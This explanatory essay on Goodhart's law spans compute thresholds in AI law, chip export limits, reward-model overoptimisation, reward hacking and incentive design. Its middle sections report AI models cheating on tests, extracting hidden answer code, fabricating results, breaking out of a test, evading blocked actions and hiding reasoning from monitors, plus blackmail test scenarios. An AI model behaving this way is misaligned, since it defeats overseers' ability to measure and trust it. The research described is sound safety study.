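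Anthropic's draft bill would give developers more reason to care about the threshold than the state laws do. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). A developer that feared such an order would gain far more from staying exempt than one that only had to publish a plan.

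### No documented gaming so far

There is no public evidence that a developer has held a training run below a legal threshold, rearranged its revenue or distilled a model to escape an AI law. The workarounds described above are all predictions. DeepSeek and Moonshot had good reasons to limit their use of computing power regardless of AI law, because American export limits made chips scarce.

Some developers could stay just below a compute threshold with little loss of performance. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds ten points to a model's score on some test. (The figure is invented, but returns do diminish in roughly this way.) A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it to 10^26 and lose only 0.8 points. One planning 10^27 would lose ten points, and probably its place among the leaders. Any bunching below the threshold should therefore come from developers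 well behind the frontier.

AI companies have little to gain from gaming the thresholds at present. A company without large revenue has only light duties under the state laws, and California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Disclosure rules also create only a small jump in obligations at the threshold. The incentive to stay below it will grow when Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and would grow further if Congress let the government block models.

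Gaming would also be hard to detect. Researchers could look for bunching among tens of thousands of French firms, but there may be only a few dozen models above 10^26 FLOP. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and outsiders' estimates are too imprecise to reveal a run that stopped just short of the threshold. An unexpectedly small run is also weak evidence of gaming, because a developer may have other reasons to use less compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, apparently because OpenAI could get faster gains from refining a smaller model.

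### Chips designed to fit export limits

The same industry has already designed products around a legal threshold when enough money was at stake. In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria, with a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

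Nvidia obeyed the rule, and its customers lost some speed, but they could still train powerful models, which the government wanted to prevent. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's newer H100 with data exchange slowed in the same way.

In October 2023 the government rewrote the limits. It dropped the test of data exchange and relied on processing performance and performance per square millimetre of chip. The second measure was meant to stop companies from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 for chips of its density. It had about 15% of the H100's processing performance but faster memory, which made it well suited to running trained models. Nvidia's best gaming card scored nearly 5,300, above the limit of 4,800, and the version for China scored about 4,700.

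These scores bunch as clearly as any of the firm sizes in the earlier cases, and published specifications make the cause easy to see. The A800 lost little of the performance that matters for training, while the H20 lost most of it. A tighter limit can therefore work even if the manufacturer designs right up to it, provided the limit applies to what makes the product dangerous.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power. The limits applied to shipping chips to China, so a Chinese developer could train a model on Nvidia's best chips in a data centre in another country. Since 19 November 2026, a new US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials can check a chip's performance on its specification sheet, but to enforce this rule they will have to find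 out who is renting the chip, possibly through several intermediaries.

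## AI models trained and tested against a measured score

In AI training, the developer acts as the regulator and the model as the agent. The developer wants helpful answers and working code, but training requires a numerical score, so it rewards one that roughly tracks them. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking when the developer did not intend the behaviour.

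### How a model learns from a score

To train a chatbot, a developer can ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices and give any answer a score, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For programming tasks, the score often comes from automated tests instead.

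A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score.

Researchers measure how far optimisation has moved a model from its starting point with the *KL divergence*. It is zero if both versions give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as the optimised version favours answers the original rarely gave. For best-of-n it is

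KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms and in units called nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats.

### The true score rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimising for a score affects the goal that the score stands for. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model as the "gold" judge in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels to make imperfect copies of the judge, then optimised chatbots to score well on the copies.

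The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

R = d(a − bd),

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the copy. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Take a = 1 and b = 0.1, which are invented values:

| d | KL (nats) | Answers needed (n) | Gain in gold score |
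|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 5 × 10^21 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 7 × 10^43 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the optimised model is no better than the original. With a copy this good, nobody could generate enough answers to reach the decline through best-of-n. Smaller copies had a larger b, so the peak comes at a smaller d. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R = d(a − b log d), but moved the model much further from the original for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

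Training the copies on more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they hardly did better than guessing. Adding a penalty for KL divergence, a common safeguard, worked no better in these experiments than stopping training earlier.

Gao and colleagues compared their results with the four Goodhart variants. The regressional variant, in which selection picks up the proxy's error along with the goal, explains why the gold score rose less than the copy's score. It cannot explain why the gold score then fell, because under the formula for normally distributed noise the goal always rises with the proxy. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, since heavy optimisation produces answers unlike any in the copy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the copy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already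 too long.

This match is an interpretation, because b measures how fast the gold score declines but not why. The length example could also be causal, if informative answers happen to be long and padding adds no information. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation with these methods too, and correcting for length did not eliminate it.

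A developer would like to know in advance how far it can safely optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-judge experiment with a much larger judge and varied the number of comparisons, M. The best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If data is the limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory also implies a stopping rule, which is to let K grow in line with log M and no faster.

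The experiments support the formula for the peak's height, but they are weaker evidence for the stopping rule. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking many values of n against the gold judge, and a developer trying to please people has no such judge.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward occasionally contains a huge error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true value plus an error. Very large errors are extremely rare if the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and much more common if it is heavy-tailed.

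Suppose one answer in a million from the starting model has an error of more than 1,000 points. If training makes such answers one in a hundred, the average score rises by at least 10 points, even if the answers are no better. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, less than half that of picking the better of two answers. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of one point, the same change would take about 5,000 nats, and any sensible penalty would prevent it. (These figures are again invented.)

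Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some models can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model while being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the model that maximises the reward minus a KL penalty becomes more and more useful as the penalty is relaxed. The heavy-tailed result shows that models with high reward and no added usefulness exist, but training might not find one.

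Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings also found little to exploit. Using the best string found in 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. But a light-tailed score only suggests light-tailed errors, and the larger of the two models had just 7 billion parameters. They also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

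The heavy-tailed result resembles the extremal variant because the proxy stops working among the highest scores. But its cause is ordinary error in the proxy, as in the regressional variant, except that the error has a different distribution from the one in the usual formula.

### Whether harmful over-optimisation is the default

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained model never fully achieves its objective, because data, model size and training time are limited, and that no objective fully captures what its developer wants. They think these gaps will plausibly make general-purpose AI worse by the developer's own standards if it is optimised enough. Because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, they call for a principled limit on it. They expect a loss of control without such a limit, though this prediction also assumes that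 capable agents will come to resist correction.

The premise that every objective is imperfect is hard to dispute, but the premise that optimisation turns harmful by default is much less secure. The second premise relies partly on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The tail of the error distribution determines which one applies.

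The other main support, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, includes a more encouraging case. If goal and error are both normally distributed with mean zero, then when optimisation pushes the proxy above a high value m, the expected goal is about

m × (var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(N) + 2c),

where G is the goal, N is the error and c is their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be high where the goal is low. With variances of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, the fraction is positive whatever the covariance, so optimisation keeps helping. If the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point on the proxy costs a quarter of a point of the goal. Optimisation can therefore do harm even without heavy tails, but here it takes an error that varies more than the goal and works against it.

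Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors accompany low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. In that example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so the rule that heavier tails are worse does not always hold either.

Maier and colleagues answer that nobody can measure the error's distribution, because nobody can write the goal down. Nobody can write down everything a developer might want, but people can still judge samples of a model's answers and notice when they get worse. The gold-judge experiments show that the turning point can be predictable when a good judge is available. The claim that it cannot be located in advance still stands for human preferences in general. But that claim also weakens their proposal to stop early and leave a safety margin, because a developer who cannot estimate the turning point does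 not know how large a margin to leave.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

Gao and colleagues set the adversarial variant aside in 2022 because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but current models can. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes cases that range from accidents to apparently planned cheating. Rogero wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

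OpenAI trained a reward model to favour a "nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, but the reward model also accidentally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT began mentioning them to users, and the habit spread when OpenAI trained later models on its answers. This fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law fairly well, since mentions of creatures may accompany a playful style without producing it.

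METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these estimates reliable. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on Sol that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

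METR's investigation of a later incident, published in August 2026, found that a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Rogero also reports figures from METR, the coding company Cursor and the research group Transluce. The rates below for impossible tasks come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.

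| Model | Setting | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of the MirrorCode tasks (METR) | tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark (Cursor) | retrieved a known fix in 63% of its successes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | cheated in 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | cheated in 37.5% |
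| Various coding agents | Real sessions with users (Transluce) | severe deception or evasion in nearly 2% |

These rates measure different things, and most come from tests where cheating was easy or no honest solution existed. The last figure is the best guide to everyday use, though it covers only the most serious cases. Research is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

Most of this is adversarial Goodhart, but it fits that category only loosely. A firm wants profit before anyone starts measuring it, whereas a model may have got its goal from training on the measure. An exploit that training found by trial and error, without the model planning it, is arguably closer to the extremal variant. Models' written reasoning gives some evidence of planning. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, models explained their reasons in 72% of cheating episodes, though they often presented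 the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

### What reduced it

Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 METR test, models cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. All the published rates are multiples of five, which suggests that each wording was tested only a few times, so some differences may be due to chance.

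Newer models seem to respond better to instructions against hacking. On the impossible coding problems, such an instruction lowered the hacking rate from 37.5% to 20% for Mythos Preview, but only from 45% to 37.5% for the older Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved using a graphical interface, a similar instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%.

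Developers can also close loopholes, which generally reduces cheating but may lead the model to try others. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get the same result with other commands.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and having another model check that reasoning for signs of cheating helps developers catch reward hacking. But if a developer trains the model to avoid those signs, it can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating. The reasoning was a useful indicator while nothing depended on it, like Chicago's census figures in Campbell's account.

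Anthropic found that models which learned to reward hack in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Another method, "inoculation prompting", targets these side effects. The developer tells the model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable. The model then learns to follow a strange instruction instead of breaking a rule, and the other bad behaviour spreads less. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that researchers do not fully understand why it works.

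### Training on cases like the test

A developer can also weaken a safety test by training on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional situations in which a model can pursue its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
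|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on situations like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on examples where a user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice did best in the audits, even though those examples looked least like the test.

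The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the subject. In the final step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

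The causal variant of Goodhart's law is the closest match. A low score on the test normally indicates good judgement, but training on cases similar to those in the test lowers the score without improving judgement much. The match is loose because nobody observed the model's judgement directly. The audits might also show an extremal failure, in which good behaviour learned in familiar situations does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

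Kutasov and colleagues warn that training of this kind makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The audits are also a proxy, so they could lose their value in the same way if Anthropic began to train on them. Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that ethical examples would stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training rewards hacking. METR raises a related worry that if future OpenAI models misbehave much less in tests, they may simply have learned to avoid detection.

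### Companies choosing which scores to publish

Developers set the measure when they train a model, as a regulator does for firms, but they are the ones being measured when customers and investors judge them by public rankings. One of the best known rankings is Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

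Choosing the best-scoring of the 27 versions is best-of-n selection applied to whole models instead of answers. Suppose the versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high on average, even though every vote is genuine. If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best score also tends to find a better model, so only part of the gain is error.

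The statistical effect is regressional, but the case is also adversarial. A company that enters 27 models and withdraws 26 has chosen to give itself more chances of a lucky score, unlike one that enters a single model and gets lucky.

Software benchmarks have similar problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and automated tests check their fixes. According to Epoch AI's page on it, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

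Together, the two flaws can make a high score a sign that a model has memorised answers. Suppose 10 of 100 problems have tests that accept only one fix and reject equally good ones. A model that solves every problem correctly, but in its own way, scores about 90. A model that scores 97 has probably seen some of the accepted fixes. Below 90, a higher score may still mean that a model programs better, so this is largely an extremal failure. The memorisation itself fits the causal variant better, or the adversarial one if a developer deliberately put the answers in the training data.

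A newer benchmark has the same problem if its solutions are also online. Cursor's 63% comes from SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.8 Max could look up fixes during the test without having memorised them.

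## How to design measures that are harder to game

Employers faced gamed measures long before AI developers did, and much of the theory comes from economists who study pay. Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

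Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that critics of paying teachers for test scores could be right even if the scores are objective and teachers respond strongly to money. Teachers have limited attention, so a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure those other tasks, the smaller the reward for the measurable one should be. Sometimes the school should pay only a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain why bonuses are much rarer than simpler theories predict. A magazine might pay a freelancer by the word but pay its staff reporters a salary.

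An employer can also redesign jobs. It can give the easily measured tasks to one worker with a strong bonus, and the rest to another with a weaker bonus. Or it can forbid activities that compete for a worker's attention. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, these restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can therefore have more freedom to run personal errands during working hours than an official on a fixed wage.

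### How much a flawed measure can achieve

The economist George Baker worked out how much a bonus can achieve when the measure is wrong. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by how far it distorts effort and how much risk it puts on the worker. Gibbons (2001) sets out a simpler version that ignores the risk in the survey *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*.

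An agent divides his effort between two activities, a = (a₁, a₂), at a personal cost of |a|²/2, which is half the sum of the squares. His effort produces a true value of f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, but the employer can measure only g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. It pays him b for each point of the measure. He gains most by choosing a = bg, so his effort follows the measure and f has no influence on it. The surplus, which is the true value minus the cost of his effort, is then

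b(f·g) − b²(g·g)/2.

This is largest when b = (f·g)/(g·g). If the employer could pay for true value directly, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. As a share of that ideal, the best the flawed measure can do is

(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g.

Suppose the first activity is useful work and the second is gaming, which produces nothing but moves the measure twice as much as work does. Then f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 2):

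| Bonus rate | Work (= true value) | Gaming | Measured performance | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The best bonus rate is 0.2, which gives a surplus of 0.1, or 20% of the ideal 0.5. At a rate of 1, the agent does as much useful work as in the ideal case but wastes so much effort on gaming that the bonus does more harm than good. As the rate increases, the surplus rises and then falls, like the over-optimisation curves for AI models, although in those experiments the true score itself fell.

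Doubling every number in g would halve the best rate and leave the surplus at 20%. An employer can correct for a measure's scale by changing the rate, but can correct for its angle only by changing the measure. If gaming moves the measure k times as much as work does, the achievable share of the surplus is 1/(1 + k²). Cutting k from 2 to 1 raises that share from 20% to 50%, and cutting it to 0.5 raises the share to 80%. Making gaming harder therefore wastes less effort and lets the employer use a stronger bonus.

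Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a good measure is one that encourages the right actions, which past correlations may not reveal. A division's earnings may track the company's share price closely because the business cycle moves both. But a manager who gets a bonus for earnings can still neglect long-term investment, which affects the share price but not this year's earnings. Headcount has the same weakness, since it can track resources well across thousands of firms and still be easy for a firm with 49 employees to change.

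The formula assumes that effort on one activity doesn't make the other more tiring. Where activities compete for attention, as they do for the teachers, a bonus can also reduce useful work that the agent would have done anyway. In other jobs, such as installing windscreens, the measure covers nearly all of the work. When an American windscreen firm switched from salaries to paying workers for each installation, output rose, partly because the new pay attracted faster workers.

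### A gamed target can be better than none

Even at the best bonus rate in the example, the agent puts twice as much effort into gaming as into work, but the result is still better than with no bonus. In a real case, the government required English hospitals in 2004 to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a share it later lowered to 95%. Managers whose hospitals did badly risked losing their jobs, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*.

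A doctor who is running out of time can meet this target by admitting a patient who might have gone home an hour later. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that doctors admitted more patients and treated them more intensively. But the policy also cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes, and mortality fell by 14%.

Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits are more likely than the extra admissions to have saved those lives, though if the admissions did save them, the apparent gaming did some good. When the researchers compared patients by severity of illness and hospital crowding, deaths fell most where waits fell most, not where admissions rose most. In an article for VoxEU, they acknowledge that this comparison does not establish cause. They conclude that the target was a cost-effective way to save lives even though it distorted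 medical decisions.

In Baker's model, the four-hour target was partly aligned with patients' health. Without it, hospitals may have had too little reason to hurry. A regulator who finds bunching just before four hours should therefore ask what would happen to patients without the target before abolishing it.

### Slopes in place of notches

The four-hour limit is a notch. A hospital gains from moving a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, but the target gives it no reason to hurry with one who has already waited five.

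Notches in pay have similar effects. Gibbons describes division managers at the food company Heinz who received a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. If the bonus had risen by the same amount for each extra dollar of earnings, the managers would have gained nothing by moving a dollar from one year to the next.

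A legislature can apply this to firms by phasing duties in. In the earlier example with invented costs, the duties cost €10,000 a year from the 50th employee, and a firm that gave up k workers lost €100 × k². Suppose the duties instead cost €400 for each employee above 49, reaching the same €10,000 at 74. A firm would still give up one worker for €100 and another for €300, but a third would cost €500 and save only €400. With one firm at each natural size, the two designs compare as follows:

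| | Notch at 50 | Slope from 50 to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that shrink | 9 | 25 |
| Firms that escape every duty | 9 | 2 |
| Jobs lost | 45 | 49 |
| Cost to firms of being too small | €28,500 | €9,700 |

In this example, the slope spreads the lost jobs over more firms without reducing the total. Each of these firms gives up only the one or two workers who would have added least, so the cost of the distortion falls by two-thirds. Far fewer firms escape the duties entirely.

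Some duties are hard to phase in. A works council's budget can grow with the payroll, but a firm cannot hold part of an election. Taxes and bank capital requirements are easier to phase in, and Japan's first VAT exemption and the Federal Reserve's proposed surcharge steps are two examples.

Replacing a threshold with a sliding scale doesn't help much if the scale rewards the wrong thing. Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier vehicles because a given target is harder for them to meet. According to a summary in *Working Papers* from E2e, a group of energy economists, this can make the rules fairer and bring compliance costs closer to equal across firms. But it also rewards weight, and *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that vehicles became heavier in response. Heavier cars use more fuel and do more damage in collisions.

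Japan's fuel-economy targets fell in steps as cars got heavier, so carmakers had particular weights to aim for. In an early draft, Ito and Sallee found that 10% of vehicles bunched at those weights. They estimated that the extra weight did $1,500 of harm per affected car, or $700 million a year in total.

In an invented example, a fuel-economy target drops from 15 to 14 km per litre once a car weighs 1,500 kg. The maker of a 1,490 kg car that travels 14.2 km per litre can comply by adding 10 kg of equipment and leaving the engine as it is. If the target instead fell smoothly, by 1 km per litre for every 100 kg, the same 10 kg would lower it by only 0.1 km per litre and the car would still fail. A smooth target would end the bunching at the threshold, but the maker of every car would then gain a little from each extra kilogram. American standards base the target on a vehicle's footprint, roughly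 the area between its wheels, which rewards larger cars in the same way.

### Less weight on what people can easily change

Lenders and welfare agencies often have to use information that people can manipulate, but they can rely on it less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies decisions in which the data become less informative the more the decision depends on them. It concludes that the decision-maker should commit to using the data less than would seem best once the data have arrived.

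A small example shows why. A lender wants to base credit limits on how much each customer would naturally save, which varies with a variance of 1. It raises the limit by w for each unit of saving it observes. Customers inflate their savings by w times their skill at gaming, which also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to natural saving. The lender can subtract the average inflation but doesn't know who inflated more. Its average squared error is

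(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the cost of underusing the data, and the second is the cost of the gaming that the rule provokes.

| Lender's approach | Weight w | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assume nobody will respond | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit the rule to new data until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A lender who assumes that borrowers won't respond to its lending rule does no better than one with no data. Refitting the rule after they respond fixes most of this, but the refitted rule still gives savings too much weight. In their slides, Frankel and Kartik describe the best policy as "flatter" than the one refitting reaches, meaning that it gives savings less weight.

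The lender has to commit to the best weight, 0.59, because it soon looks too cautious. Customers game relatively little at that weight, so a statistician who took the data at face value would recommend 0.74 and predict an error of 0.26. Once customers noticed the change, they would game more, and the error would rise to 0.37.

The weight a lender puts on savings may also never settle, however often the lender refits it. If gaming skill has a variance of 9 instead of 1, a lender that starts with a weight of 1 and keeps refitting ends up swinging between about 0.13 and 0.87. Customers game heavily when the weight is high, so the lender cuts it. They then game less, which makes their savings look trustworthy again, and the lender raises the weight.

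In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider a formula that scores people on several features. If the cost of faking a feature rises with the square of the change, the bias from gaming is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Splitting a weight of 0.6 evenly between two equally informative features would reduce that sum from 0.36 to 0.18, halving the bias, provided that both features are equally hard to fake and people have to fake them separately.

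Statisticians already use ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, to keep a formula from fitting random noise. Hennessy and Goodhart's result gives a second reason to use it. But this penalty is wrong if how hard a number is to fake depends on the percentage change. That might be true of phone calls, since someone who makes 100 calls a week can more easily add ten than someone who makes five. For such cases, Hennessy and Goodhart propose working out how people would respond to each candidate formula and choosing the one that predicts best after people have responded.

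Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tried an approach of this sort with people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan. They built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them each week, sometimes for a particular behaviour, such as sending texts, and sometimes for using the phone as a high earner would. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

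In some weeks participants were paid for a single behaviour, which showed how easy each behaviour was to change. Each US cent offered per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people they called then by only about 0.5. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, probably because they need someone else's cooperation, just as a false sales figure is harder to sustain when the customer has an invoice. Complicated statistics, such as the variation in the length of calls, were harder to change than simple averages.

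Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to build scoring rules that gave less weight to what people could easily fake. They then told some participants exactly how the rules worked. Disclosure made the standard rules' predictions 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the adjusted rules' predictions 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 percentage points).

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the phone data were weak predictors. In the 2020 version, simple rules with three features explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of that in intelligence scores. A real lender would also have to repeat the experiments as customers found new tricks. The researchers tried to allow for this by asking focus groups for the best ways to change each behaviour and discussing methods with the participants.

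Gaming does not always make a prediction worse. If the people a lender wants to reach can change a behaviour more easily than others can, the lender can learn something from the change itself. In Kenya, people who considered themselves good with technology found gaming easier. That pattern might help an employer hiring programmers but would mislead an agency trying to identify poor people.

### Secret and random criteria

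A regulator can also hide the formula. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier for him. He concentrates on the easy one if he knows how the employer will reward them, but not knowing gives him a reason to do some of each.

Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks and earns £10 per unit of output. He produces 1.2 units an hour on the easy task and 1 on the other. If the employer pays for both, he spends all his time on the easy task and earns £120. Now suppose the employer will toss a coin afterwards to decide which task to pay for. Ten hours on the easy task would earn him either £120 or nothing, an average of £60. Five hours on each would earn him either £60 or £50, an average of £55. A cautious worker splits his time, giving up £5 on average to avoid the risk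 of earning nothing.

This method depends on the person being measured disliking risk. A large company that faces many such gambles a year may care only about its average result, so it would stay with the easy task. Ederer and colleagues also stress that opaque schemes put more risk on workers, and an employer may have to pay them for bearing it. They still find settings in which opaque schemes work better than transparent ones.

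Legislatures can seldom keep a threshold secret, because firms need to know whether the law applies to them. Keeping automated scoring secret also conflicts with rules such as the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Björkegren and colleagues add that a secret formula may fail without warning when people work it out, which could do great harm in finance.

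Random checks under a published rule avoid most of these problems. After the year ends, a bank regulator could pick one day at random and use that day's figures instead of those for 31 December. If the bank in the earlier example cut its indicator from 100 to 90 for ten days, the indicator's expected value would be 99.7, the same as under daily averaging. The bank would have to report figures for one day instead of 365, although it would need records good enough to reconstruct any day. But its capital requirement would depend partly on luck, and a bank that was unusually large on the chosen day could fairly complain.

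### Judgement in place of a formula

Many employers set part of their workers' pay by judgment instead of a formula. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer famous for paying workers by output, bases about half of their pay on a supervisor's opinion of their cooperation, dependability and ideas. At Citicorp, salespeople helped to judge the bank's currency traders, even though the traders' profits were easy to measure. Gibbons also cites a study by Hayes and Schaefer, which found that the part of chief executives' pay that current results did not explain helped to predict later results. Boards therefore seem to know things that the measures don't capture.

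An employer who awards bonuses by judgement can take account of a trick that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. But a court cannot easily enforce a promise to pay for good work that only the two parties can recognise, so the employer must value its reputation more than the money it would save by breaking the promise. If it could save £10,000 by refusing a deserved bonus, but would lose £3,000 every year afterwards because nobody trusted it, it would keep its word only if it discounted the future by less than 30% a year.

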